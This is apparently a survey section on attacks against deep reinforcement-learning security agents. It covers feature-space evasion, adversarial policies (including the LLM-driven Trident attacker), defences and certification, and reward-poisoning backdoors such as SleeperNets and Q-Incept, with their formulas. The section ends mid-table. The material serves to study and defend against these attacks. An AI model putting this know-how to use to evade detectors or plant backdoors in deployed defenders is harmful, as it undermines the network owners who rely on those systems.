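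The 2025 paper describes its own detector in enough detail to show what kind of task it learns. The state is one record of a network connection, with 76 features. The action is a verdict, "attack" or "benign", and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the record's label. During training, the program draws two records at random and treats one as the current state and the other as the next. The Q-value of verdict a on record x is therefore

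Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · E[maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)]

Because x′ is a random record, the last term is the same for both verdicts, so their values differ only through the reward. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0 (invented values), the Q-value of "attack" is a constant plus the probability that x is an attack, which an ordinary classifier also estimates. Zhang and colleagues also set γ to 0.001, which makes the constant almost zero, and after training they add a softmax layer and use the network as a classifier. Because the records are independent, the agent has no sequence of decisions to plan, although Zhang and colleagues argue that this independence makes a Markov decision process appropriate.

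Attacking such a detector is ordinary evasion, because its verdicts don't affect which records come next. The attacker's objective over a whole episode therefore splits into a separate problem for each record, and Zhang and colleagues solve each one with a classification loss whose target label is "benign". The task would be different if, for example, the detector blocked connections, because an intruder would then try another route and an error on one record would change the records that followed. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a second agent selects records that are hard for the detector to classify, but this affects only the order of the training data, not live traffic.

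*Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning-based intrusion detection* (Merzouk, Neal and colleagues, 2024) compares five training algorithms on three datasets. One dataset contains messages between car components, each with an identifier and eight one-byte values. The 80 detectors trained on it cover every combination of the five algorithms, four network depths and four widths. Almost all caught every attack on clean data. With perturbations of 0.1, detectors trained with the actor-critic method A2C missed about 80% of attacks on average. Those trained with three other algorithms, including the deep Q-network and PPO, missed 50 to 60%, and those trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, missed 37%. The largest networks were the most robust, missing fewer than 40% in all but one combination of algorithm and attack.

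Zhang and colleagues note that the perturbations in both studies changed every feature without regard to which changes are possible. This is a serious limitation for car messages, because an attacker who alters every byte of a message probably also alters what it makes the car do.

### One perturbation for every connection

To try to make their own attack more realistic, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only five features of a connection: its duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. They recalculated eight others from those five, such as mean packet size and packets per second, and kept the remaining 63 fixed. This rules out the impossible connection from the first section, whose mean packet size contradicted its totals, but it doesn't cover every dependency. For example, padding a packet can also change the largest packet size, which they did not recalculate.

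The attack uses a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any malicious record. To build it, the attacker goes through about 600 training records. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a record's verdict, the attacker takes a gradient step towards "benign", adds it to the perturbation and clips the result to ±ε. An improved version replaces the classification loss with the correlation between the network's activations on the perturbation alone and on the perturbed record. Maximising this correlation is meant to make the perturbation dominate the verdict.

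The target was a deep Q-network that classified 99.78% of test records correctly after training on CICIDS2018, a public dataset of recorded benign and attack traffic. With ε at 0.03, the improved perturbation made the network miss about 90% of attacks. Accuracy fell only to about 65%, because 62% of the test records were benign and the network still classified most of these correctly. Under the first universal perturbation and the two record-by-record attacks, the share of attacks missed levelled off at about 40%.

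A universal perturbation did better than attacks tailored to each record, although the best tailored attack must do at least as well, since it can always use the universal perturbation. The gradient attacks must therefore have been far from optimal, and testing with them alone would have made the detector look much safer than it was. The restrictions on features cut the iterative attack's performance by more than half.

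These results come from feature space, meaning that the researchers changed rows in a dataset and did not send packets. The attacker also had full access to the model. An intruder can pad or delay outgoing traffic, but the number of bytes coming back depends partly on the server. An ε of 0.03 can also allow a large change, because it means 3% of a feature's range in the data. If the longest connection lasts two minutes, the attacker can add 3.6 seconds to one that normally takes a few milliseconds.

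### Training against false observations

An obvious defence is adversarial training, which often works for classifiers, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found it mostly ineffective for policies. They compared standard deep Q-networks, networks trained with half of their frames under attack, and their own method, SA-DQN. The attack at test time was projected gradient descent with ten steps and a maximum change of 1/255 per pixel. The table gives average scores over 50 games, without → with the attack:

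| Game | Standard training | Half the frames attacked in training | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10.1 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25.4 → 0 | 33.9 → 23.7 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

Pong scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). Training the agents on attacked frames did not protect them from attacks, and it made them play worse when there was no attack. A likely reason is that a misled agent gathers poor experience to learn from, whereas a classifier's training data don't depend on its predictions.

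SA-DQN adds a penalty to the training loss without changing the agent's experience. Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation. In effect, a\* serves as the label that reinforcement learning otherwise lacks. The method searches B(s) for the observation on which another action's Q-value most exceeds that of a\*, and training then reduces that excess until a\* leads by a small margin. Suppose restoring the server is the best action, but on one nearby false observation waiting has a Q-value of −0.9 and restoring has −1.2. The excess is 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to remove it.

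Zhang, Chen and colleagues also showed how much the choice of attack matters when testing a defence. A standard PPO agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,168 on average. Random noise reduced this to 2,915, while their strongest attack reduced it to 734 under the same limit on each change to the observations. Agents trained with their penalty scored about 1,200 to 1,400 under the strongest attacks, so the defence prevented only part of the damage.

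In later work, members of the same group trained the attacker as well. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain that reinforcement learning can find the strongest attacker against a fixed policy by rewarding the attacker for the agent's losses. Their method alternates between training the attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker. They report the best results of the time under strong attacks in a few simulated control tasks. Agents with a memory of past observations could be more robust. Memory would help a network defender recognise that a reading showing a server as clean is suspicious if the server was compromised a minute ago and nobody has restored it.

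### A certified radius for a policy

Training against known attacks does not rule out a stronger one. Policy smoothing provides a guarantee by adding random noise to the agent's observations, both in testing and in use. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The defender runs the noisy agent many times (10,000 episodes in Wang and colleagues' tests) and calculates a lower bound p on the probability that its return reaches some level C. Under any attack whose combined length over the episode is at most τ, that probability is still at least

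Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.4, an attack of length 0.2 leaves a guaranteed probability of 0.78. At length 0.5 the guarantee falls to 0.51 and at length 1 to 0.11. Combining these bounds for many levels of C gives a lower bound on the expected return. The certified radius is the largest τ for which that bound stays above a return the defender has chosen.

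The guarantee holds because the noise hides small changes, so the agent's behaviour cannot depend on them much. More noise extends the guarantee to larger attacks but makes the agent play worse. Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, trains an agent to perform better under this noise. They showed that an agent can tolerate a larger change at a given step when the gap between its best and second-best Q-values is wider, so they added a term to the training loss that widens the gap. Adding this term directly to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values, so they train two networks. A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way, and the deployed network imitates the reference network's choice of actions while widening the gap.

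Wang and colleagues tested CAMP in a pole-balancing task, a driving simulator and three Atari games. In one version of the pole-balancing task, CAMP doubled the certified return for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1, compared with agents trained on noisy observations alone. The gains in the Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most environments.

Agents under attack scored higher than their certified returns, partly because a certificate covers the worst case. The researchers point out that their attacks also used the budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps where an error would do the most harm. Lin and colleagues had shown the value of timing an attack, so these attack results probably make the agents look more robust than they are. The certificates do not have this weakness, because they cover every way of dividing the budget among the steps.

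### What a radius means when observations are bits

The certificates measure attacks by length, which suits pole angles and pixel brightness. Network observations are often binary. CAGE 2, an earlier challenge built on the CybORG simulator, gives its defender agent an observation of 52 bits. Flipping one bit changes one number by 1, and flipping k bits moves the observation by

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √k

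The smallest change an attacker can make to this observation therefore has length 1, so a certified radius of 0.5 does not cover even one flipped bit. The certificate would be mathematically correct, but it would only cover changes such as adding 0.3 to a bit, which correspond to nothing on the network. A radius of 2 would cover only four flips in the whole episode, because the budget applies to all steps together. Hiding one bit for 25 steps takes a budget of 5, and hiding it for 100 steps takes 10.

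Adding more noise does not solve the problem. The table shows how often noise makes a bit look more like its opposite (a 0 above 0.5, or a 1 below it), and what the smoothing formula guarantees after a single flip if the agent reached its target return 90% of the time before the attack:

| σ | Chance of misreading a bit | Bits misread out of 52, on average | Guaranteed probability after one flip |
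|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 31% | 16 | 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 21 | 0.78 |

The last column is optimistic for the larger values of σ, because an agent that misreads a third of its bits is unlikely to reach the same target 90% of the time. The problem only affects observations that change in whole steps. In the CICIDS2018 data, changing five scaled features by 0.03 each moves a record by only 0.07, before any other features are recalculated, so a radius of 0.5 could be meaningful there.

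A certificate that counted flipped bits instead of measuring the length of a perturbation would use the right units, but some flips would still be harmful under any policy. In image tasks, two observations that differ by faint noise nearly always require the same action, so a policy that treats them alike loses little. In security, a flipped bit can change whether a server appears clean or compromised. If the attacker can make a compromised server look clean, an agent without memory has to treat it as it would a clean one.

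Suppose the agent loses 1 point for restoring the server, whether or not it is compromised, 3.42 points for leaving a compromised server alone, and nothing for leaving a clean one alone. Restoring after a "clean" reading is worthwhile only if more than 29% of such readings come from compromised servers (1/3.42). Below that share, the best policy is to wait and accept the loss when the reading is false. To do better, the agent needs evidence the attacker has not tampered with, such as a second sensor on another machine or a record of earlier observations.

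## Adaptive attackers against network-defence agents

An intruder can attack a defender agent by behaving in ways the agent never met in training, without tampering with what it learns from or observes. Suppose the imagined company's agent practised only against intruders who head straight for the database. It may have learned to guard the file server and ignore laptops far from that route. If an intruder takes over those laptops one by one, the sensors will record this accurately, but the agent may still respond badly. The intruder needs no access beyond the network they are already on.

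The agent's return depends on the intruder's strategy as well as on its own policy. Write J(π, μ) for the expected return when the agent follows policy π and the intruder follows strategy μ. Training usually fixes one strategy μ₀, written by a programmer, and looks for the policy with the highest J(π, μ₀). The attacker then takes that policy as given and looks for

μ\* = the strategy μ that minimises J(π, μ)

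As with false observations, reinforcement learning can find such a strategy when the defender's policy is fixed, and researchers call the result an adversarial policy. A good return against μ₀ does not limit how low the return against μ\* can be.

### From simulated robots to Go

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, in *Adversarial Policies*. They froze trained policies for two-player games between simulated humanoid robots and trained an opponent against each. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker they trained fell to the ground instead of blocking and moved its limbs in ways the runner had never seen, and the runner often fell over too. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner nearly always won. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations of its opponent, although the attacker never altered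 them directly.

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that very strong policies have the same weakness. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, although amateurs can easily beat the attacker. KataGo's developers then began training it on the kind of position it had misjudged. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

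### How Trident trains an attacker

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to network defence with three language models that work in sequence. The first summarises the log of an earlier simulated intrusion. The second, the planner, writes a strategy from the summary. The third turns the strategy into a program that directs the attacker for a whole episode. Training updates only the planner, which has 7 billion parameters.

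The planner makes one decision per episode and receives one reward for it, a setup called a contextual bandit. Choosing every move would require running the language model hundreds of times per episode. The program can still react to events because it can contain conditional rules, such as giving up on a host after several failures.

The reward comes from counting events in the log. For an episode of T steps on CAGE 4, it is

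R = 0.2·impacts + 0.3·root + 0.1·user + 0.05·scans + 2·(total of these four counts)/T − 0.1·failed exploits − 0.05·invalid actions

An impact disrupts a service. "Root" counts the times the attacker gained full control of a host, and "user" counts the times it gained limited control. In an invented episode of 500 steps with 30 impacts, 15 root, 20 user, 50 scans and 40 failed exploits, the reward is 6 + 4.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 0.46 − 4 = 11.46. A program that crashes gets −5.

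For each log summary, the planner writes eight strategies, and the simulator runs all of them. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each strategy's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the planner more likely to write strategies that scored above the mean and less likely to write those that scored below it. The reward doesn't include the defender's return, but on CAGE 4 the defender's return tended to fall as the reward rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94.

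The planner has no access to the defender's weights, and a program that tries to read hidden simulator data incurs a large penalty. But training a planner for one CAGE 4 defender took 2,400 practice episodes, and each defender needed its own planner. A real intruder could hardly attempt 2,400 break-ins on a company's network unnoticed, so they would need a copy of the defender and a good simulation of the network. Masukawa and colleagues did not test an attacker who practises on a surrogate.

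### Large losses and a misleading average

CAGE 4 simulates an enterprise network with five defender agents and a new set of hosts in every episode. The agents lose points when simulated users cannot work or when the attacker disrupts services, so returns are negative. On this simulator Masukawa and colleagues attacked four defenders, all with frozen policies. One represents the network as a graph (GNN), two are versions of H-MARL, in which a master policy chooses among specialised ones, and one trains each agent separately (MARL). They also attacked a defender on CyberWheel, a simulator with 15 hosts on which the defender earns points when the attacker falls for decoys. The table gives the defenders' mean returns:

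| Defender | Standard scripted attacker | Plain PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

The paper's main result is a mean degradation of 628% on CAGE 4. Degradation is the extra loss divided by the loss against the scripted attacker, so for the GNN it is (2,084 − 202)/202, or 930%. The losses in points are a better guide to the harm, because the division makes the harm look smaller for a defender that was already doing badly. The second version of H-MARL, which was already doing badly, lost a further 1,301 points, a degradation of 138%. H-MARL Expert lost only 717 more, but its degradation is 541%. Adding up the four defenders' losses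 before dividing gives 376% instead of 628%.

For comparison, Rice and colleagues measured a return of −6,593 when CAGE 4 defenders took no action and faced the scripted attacker. All four defenders scored much better than that against Trident, although an undefended network would presumably score below −6,593 against Trident.

Masukawa and colleagues also trained an attacker with PPO and no language model. It trained for 4 million simulator steps per defender, compared with Trident's 1.2 million on CAGE 4. It was weak on CAGE 4, where the second version of H-MARL did better against it than against the scripted attacker. On CyberWheel it was slightly stronger than Trident, so a language model was unnecessary on that simulator.

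The plain attacker's weakness on CAGE 4 probably has more to do with the attacker than with the defenders. It had to choose among every combination of action and host, on a network that changed each time. Trident only adjusted a working script's action probabilities, host priorities and handling of new observations. CAGE 4 also discards commands sent to an agent that is still busy with its last action. The script avoids this by waiting, but an attacker that chooses every action itself may lose moves, though nobody has measured whether this happened.

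The CyberWheel result also needs careful interpretation, because the defender's return alone does not measure how many real servers the attacker disrupted. An attacker can push that return towards zero just by avoiding decoys. When Masukawa and colleagues removed the penalty for touching decoys from Trident's reward, attacker and defender both scored higher, since each earned points whenever the attacker hit a decoy.

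Some of Trident's effect on CAGE 4 needed no training. The untrained planner already caused a mean degradation of 183%, although that figure excludes programs that crashed, while Trident's includes them. These defenders can also do worse than they did against Trident. In a variant that gave the third model only one attempt to write a working program, H-MARL Expert fell to −1,358 in one of three runs.

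### A hand-written attacker on the same benchmark

Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand, called Wrecker, that changes the same kinds of settings as Trident. The standard script records whether each host it knows is discovered, scanned, under limited control or under full control. Each turn, it picks a host and draws an action using the probabilities for that host's stage. Wrecker raises the probability of exploiting a scanned host from 0.5 to 0.8, and of turning limited control into full control from 0.5 to 0.9. On a host it fully controls, Wrecker mostly disrupts services, while the standard script spends up to half its turns there looking for more hosts.

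Unlike the script, Wrecker also prioritises some hosts over others, putting 64% of the weight on those it already fully controls.

Rice and colleagues ran Wrecker against the two CAGE 4 defenders with publicly released weights. One is H-MARL Expert and the other is KEEP, the design that Trident's authors retrained as their GNN. KEEP's return fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Intermediate versions of the attacker show which change did the damage to KEEP:

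| Attacker | KEEP's return |
|---|---|
| Standard script | −187 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, no priorities among hosts | −317 |
| The same, with 4% of the weight on fully controlled hosts | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

With the changes added in this order, the new action probabilities account for 130 of the 928 points lost and the priority for controlled hosts accounts for the rest. KEEP therefore does badly against an intruder that keeps returning to hosts it already controls, which is an obvious tactic. Other changes to the script made little difference or helped KEEP. Against eight scripted attackers from Trident's collection, most of which concentrate on one part of the network, KEEP scored between −99 and −206.

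Trident's learned attacker did no better than Wrecker against H-MARL Expert (−850 against −843). Against KEEP's design, Wrecker lowered the score by 928 points and Trident by 1,881, so an attacker with no learning achieved about half of Trident's effect. These comparisons are rough because Trident attacked a retrained copy of KEEP, and Wrecker's designer already knew which settings Trident had changed. Rice and colleagues did not run Wrecker against the other two CAGE 4 defenders. Still, a hand-written table of probabilities was enough to expose a serious weakness in both reference defenders.

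A harsher attacker would hurt any defender, so a lower return alone does not prove that a policy fails because the attack is unfamiliar. For comparison, Rice and colleagues include a rule that uses the true state of the network to restore compromised hosts. Its score against Wrecker, inferred from their figures, is about −275, so a defender with perfect information can avoid most of the damage. KEEP and H-MARL receive only incomplete and sometimes false alerts, and these experiments do not separate the effect of poor information from that of an unfamiliar attacker.

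### Noise and a hidden charge in the scores

Rice and colleagues used Wrecker in their audit of CAGE 4, which found that much of the variation in scores is due to chance. KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for these draws, so the same policy gets a different score each time. In four evaluations of KEEP on the same 100 episodes, 89% of the variance in an episode's outcome came from the draws and their consequences. The other 11% came from differences between episodes, such as the network's layout.

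As a result, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points against the standard script and 32 against Wrecker. Two evaluations of the same policy differed by as much as 15 points against the script and 89 against Wrecker. The way KEEP selects actions has an even larger effect, since its return against the script falls from −187 to −552 if it always takes the most probable action instead of sampling one.

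The audit also found that every command to restore a host loses the team one point, a penalty missing from the benchmark's published reward tables. A Restore takes five steps, during which the simulator silently discards any new command to the agent but still deducts the point if that command is a Restore. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it a command. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP's return fell from −187 to −287 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −282. H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, so its score fell even though the network was just as well protected.

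The penalty also applies to Restore commands that run. KEEP issues about 77 Restore commands per episode, and the penalties for them account for 41% of its loss against the script. H-MARL Expert issues 37. That difference accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so H-MARL Expert's better score is weak evidence that it protects the network better. Fewer than five points separate first and second place on the official leaderboard, so their order could be due to chance if those entries' scores vary as much as KEEP's.

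The main finding about Wrecker holds despite both problems. Wrecker lowered the two defenders' scores by 928 and 706 points, many times the noise, and the Restore charge makes up only 7% and 5% of their losses against it. Noise cannot explain Trident's effect either, and discarded Restores probably do not explain it for KEEP's design and H-MARL Expert, because both wait for their agents. The audit did not examine the other two CAGE 4 defenders.

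Percentages are much less reliable because they depend on whether the Restore charge is counted. Under Wrecker, KEEP's loss rises by 496% with the charge included and by 848%, from 110 to 1,042 points, without it. The charge makes up a much larger share of the smaller loss, so including it lowers the percentage increase.

### A switched attacker and a switched order of moves

Defenders trained and tested against a single scripted attacker are common. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They started with 1,603 papers and kept 363 that were from highly ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 from 2018 to 2025 used deep reinforcement learning as their main method on a security task. Two reviewers independently checked each of the 66 for 11 methodological pitfalls. They agreed on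 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear. The papers had more than five pitfalls on average.

One of the pitfalls is failing to account for conditions that change over time. Of the 66 papers, 23 (35%) ignored such changes and 13 (20%) dealt with only some of them. The other 30 either handled them properly or studied a task without any, so the share that fell short is higher among papers on tasks where conditions do change. The most common mistake was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour. The percentages describe the wider field rather than network defence in particular, because only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as the CAGE 4 defenders.

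McFadden and colleagues also measured what happens when conditions change, using MiniCAGE, a version of the CAGE 2 challenge with 13 hosts. It has two scripted attackers. B-line goes straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to compromise the whole network on the way. The researchers trained defenders against one attacker or a mixture of both and tested each against all three possibilities. A perfect defence scores 0:

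| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. This is partly because Meander is harder to stop, since even the defender trained against Meander scored only −61.0. The B-line defender lost 43 points more than that because it had trained against a different attacker.

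Changing the order of moves hurt performance similarly. In the original task, the defender moves before the attacker in each step. A defender trained this way scored −17.2 in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first was much less sensitive, scoring −15.8 in its own order and −21.0 in the other. Attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns, so an agent that depends on the order of moves has learned a feature of the simulator that real intrusions don't share.

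### Training against varied attackers

An obvious response is to train the defender against more than one attacker. In the MiniCAGE table, a defender trained against both attackers improved on the weakest results, scoring 39 points more against B-line than the defender trained only on Meander, and 25 more against Meander than the defender trained only on B-line. However, it scored 21 points less against B-line and 18 less against Meander than the defenders trained only on those attackers. When the test used both attackers, it scored 1.2 points more than the defender trained only on B-line, well within the margin of error.

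The advantage of mixed training is smaller still if the attacker adapts. An intruder who knows which defender it faces would choose whichever strategy does more damage. The defender trained against B-line would then score −104.1, the one trained against Meander −79.0, and the one trained against both −79.2. By this measure, mixed training was no better than training against Meander alone.

The defender could do better by picking a policy at random before each episode. If it used the policy trained against Meander 68% of the time and the mixed policy 32% of the time, its expected return would be about −67 against either attacker, so an intruder who didn't know which policy was running would gain nothing by switching. Nobody appears to have tested this approach. The calculation covers only two attackers, and the margins of error in the table reach 18 points in either direction.

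Varying the order of moves during training also helped only partly. When the attacker moved first, a defender trained in both orders scored −28.4, far better than the −72.7 of a defender that had always moved first in training. But when the test mixed the two orders, the defender trained in both scored −24.6, worse than the −18.3 of a defender trained only with the attacker moving first.

Training against varied attackers also does little good if the real attacker differs from all of them. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained several defenders for the CAGE 2 challenge, most of them against both the B-line and Meander attackers. Their best entry combined many policies by voting and took second place in the competition. When the researchers tested their defenders against a strategy that none had met, overall performance fell, even though the new attacker was less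 efficient than those in training.

The winning entry in that competition instead used one policy trained against each attacker and a third that chose between them. If the choice were always right, the MiniCAGE figures suggest an average of about −40, compared with about −60 for mixed training. But the third policy has to recognise the attacker, and an intruder could begin like B-line and then change its behaviour.

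A more direct remedy is to train the defender against the attacker that caused the damage. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs. Averaged over three evaluations each, the runs regained 26, 72 and 109 of the roughly 928 points KEEP had lost to Wrecker. In three more runs against a weaker Wrecker, with 32% of the weight on controlled hosts instead of 64%, one gained 70 points and the others ended 52 and 124 points below the original policy. All these runs started from a finished policy and kept its original learning rates, so training from scratch against Wrecker might do better.

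McFadden and colleagues recommend training attacker and defender together, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did for false observations. Such training can repeat itself, because a defender that adapts to the latest attacker may forget how to handle an earlier one. Keeping past attackers in the training mix reduces this risk but makes each round longer. Masukawa and colleagues suggest using Trident as the attacker, but they kept every defender frozen and left joint training to future work.

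Adapting may be easier for the attacker than for the defender. Masukawa and colleagues trained their GNN defender for 500,000 episodes, and training a planner to attack it took 2,400. The planner needs far more computation per episode, and the defender may not need full retraining each time. But if adapting to each new attacker takes even a tenth of the defender's original training, the defender will need about twenty times as many episodes as the attacker.

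## Backdoors in trained policies

The attackers in the previous section had to find weaknesses that training had left in a defender agent, but an attacker who reaches the agent before the company installs it can plant one. Suppose the imagined company buys its response policy from a supplier, and someone has tampered with it so that the agent leaves every host alone whenever a chosen trigger appears. An intruder who knows the trigger can then disable the agent at will. Without the trigger, the agent isolates and restores hosts as usual, so it passes the company's tests.

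The poisoning that Han and colleagues studied made agents worse at their normal task, which an operator might notice. A backdoor attacker instead wants the agent to keep its normal return when the trigger is absent and to take a chosen target action when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered observations on which the agent takes the target action.

### Triggers and harm that extend over time

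An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by adding the trigger to some training examples and changing their labels. Reinforcement learning uses no such labels, so the attacker has to make the target action look better than every alternative, even when its later consequences are counted. If ignoring a compromised file server loses the agent many points later, the false training data has to offset that whole loss.

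The harm also takes longer to appear than in a classifier, where a trigger changes only the verdict on the input that contains it. If a trigger makes a defending agent wait once, just as an intruder reaches the file server, the agent may lose the database several steps later. An analyst who examined the step at which the intruder took the database might find an ordinary observation and a sensible response to it.

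The trigger can be a series of events, such as the opponent's moves in BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player games. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains one network to imitate a mixture of games won and games lost quickly. The network plays to win until the opponent makes the trigger moves, then plays to lose. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) cites another attack, on networks with a memory of past observations, whose effect continues after the trigger has disappeared. Memory can therefore keep a backdoor active, although it could also help an agent recognise false observations.

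On the company network, this kind of trigger might be scans of three particular hosts in a fixed order. The intruder could produce it with ordinary moves, and no single observation would look strange. None of the experiments described below tests such a trigger on a network-defence simulator.

### Fixed rewards and their limits

TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019) was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. It attacked agents learning to play Atari games. During training, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to a fraction of the observations. For those observations, the attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. A stronger version sometimes forces the agent to take the target action.

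Rathbun and colleagues proved that fixed rewards cannot work in every task. In a simple example from their later work, the agent chooses between two actions. One ends the episode with no reward, and the other earns nothing immediately but one point at every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second action has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. An attacker who wants the agent to end the episode when it observes the trigger would fail with TrojDRL's rewards, because ending the episode is worth 1 and continuing is worth −1 + 9 = 8. The attacker would need rewards larger than 4.5 in size, or 49.5 if γ were 0.99.

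Fixed rewards can also disrupt normal behaviour. In another example, an agent can reach its goal by a short route or a long one. The bonus it can collect in each triggered state makes the long route more rewarding, so the agent takes that route even without the trigger, which might alert its owner.

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets adjusts the false reward to whatever happens later in the episode. In a triggered state, the attacker replaces the reward with

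r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γ V(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action, and 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from the next state onwards. The value of an action is its reward plus γ V(s′), so the two V terms cancel. The target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action exactly 0, whatever the consequences.

In the two-action example, continuing leads to a state worth 10 points, so γ V(s′) is 9. The attacker sets the reward for continuing to −9, which cancels the 9 from later rewards and leaves a total of 0. Ending the episode is worth 1, so it becomes the better choice.

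The attacker also corrects the reward for the step before the trigger, so that reaching a triggered state is worth as much as reaching the same state without the trigger. Otherwise the agent might learn to seek or avoid triggered states, which would change its normal behaviour.

An attacker who changes rewards during an episode cannot know V(s′), the value of the next state. In SleeperNets, the attacker therefore waits until the episode ends, estimates V(s′) from the rewards that followed, and edits the record of the episode before the agent learns from it. This requires the same access to the training machine as an attack during the episode, but gives the attacker more information.

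Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy for the poisoned task is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also proved that it is optimal in normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the exact values and that triggered states never occur naturally. The results apply only to optimal policies, which a neural network may not reach in finite training.

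SleeperNets had a 100% success rate on all six tasks tested: two Atari games, two driving simulators, a simulated robot car and a Bitcoin trading task, each with three training runs. None of these tasks involves network defence. The agents kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. A version of TrojDRL that could not force actions succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time. Once it reached 100%, SleeperNets could poison fewer steps, down to 0.0006% of them in the trading task.

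### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

In the Atari game Q\*bert, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the backdoor attacks TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A simple check would find these out-of-range rewards, and many training programs clip or rescale rewards anyway, which removes most of their effect. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require every false reward to lie within the original task's reward range.

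Because their attack can change rewards only slightly, it also changes the recorded actions. Like SleeperNets, it works on completed episodes. It looks for steps at which the agent chose a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from a false record in which taking the target action when the trigger was present led to a good outcome.

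In the two-action example, the attacker records a choice to continue as a choice to end the episode, which is the target action. The rewards that followed stay in the record, so ending the episode appears to be worth 10: the original 9 plus a bonus of 1 for the target action. That is one more than continuing is worth, and no single reward exceeds 1. The same paper proves that forcing the agent to take the target action, as TrojDRL sometimes does, changes how often the agent tries the action but not what the action is worth.

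The theoretical version of the attack also limits the bonus for the target action. To keep the value of normal states unchanged, the attacker must subtract γ times the bonus from the previous step's reward, r̂. That reward cannot fall below L, the lowest the task allows, so the bonus can be at most (r̂ − L)/γ. With L = 0, γ = 0.9 and r̂ = 0.45, the largest bonus is 0.5, which reduces the previous reward to 0.

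Under these rules, Rathbun and colleagues proved the same two kinds of guarantee as for SleeperNets. The attack they tested, Q-Incept, is less exact. It sets the triggered step's reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is the target action, and to the lowest otherwise. It then corrects the previous step's reward but clips that correction, so the correction may not cancel the change completely. Q-Incept trains its own deep Q-network on the agent's experience to estimate which actions were good or bad, and preferentially poisons the steps where the choice of action mattered most.

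Q-Incept had a 100% success rate on four Atari games and the robot car after poisoning 0.1% to 0.3% of steps. It did worse on a driving task in which a wrong merge causes a crash and ends the episode, reaching 62% with 10% of steps poisoned. When the researchers gave it a fully trained Q-network, its success rate on that task rose to 93%. The attack's success therefore depends on how quickly the attacker can learn which actions are good.

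### The test on a network-defence simulator

Q-Incept is the only attack in this section whose designers tested it on a network-defence simulator. They trained a CAGE 2 defender with PPO for 5 million steps. The target action was to do nothing. They ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets on the same task, with the same limit on rewards, and averaged the results over five training runs:

| Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept success rate | SleeperNets success rate | TrojDRL success rate | Return without the trigger after Q-Incept |
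|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0% | 0% | −44 or −49 |
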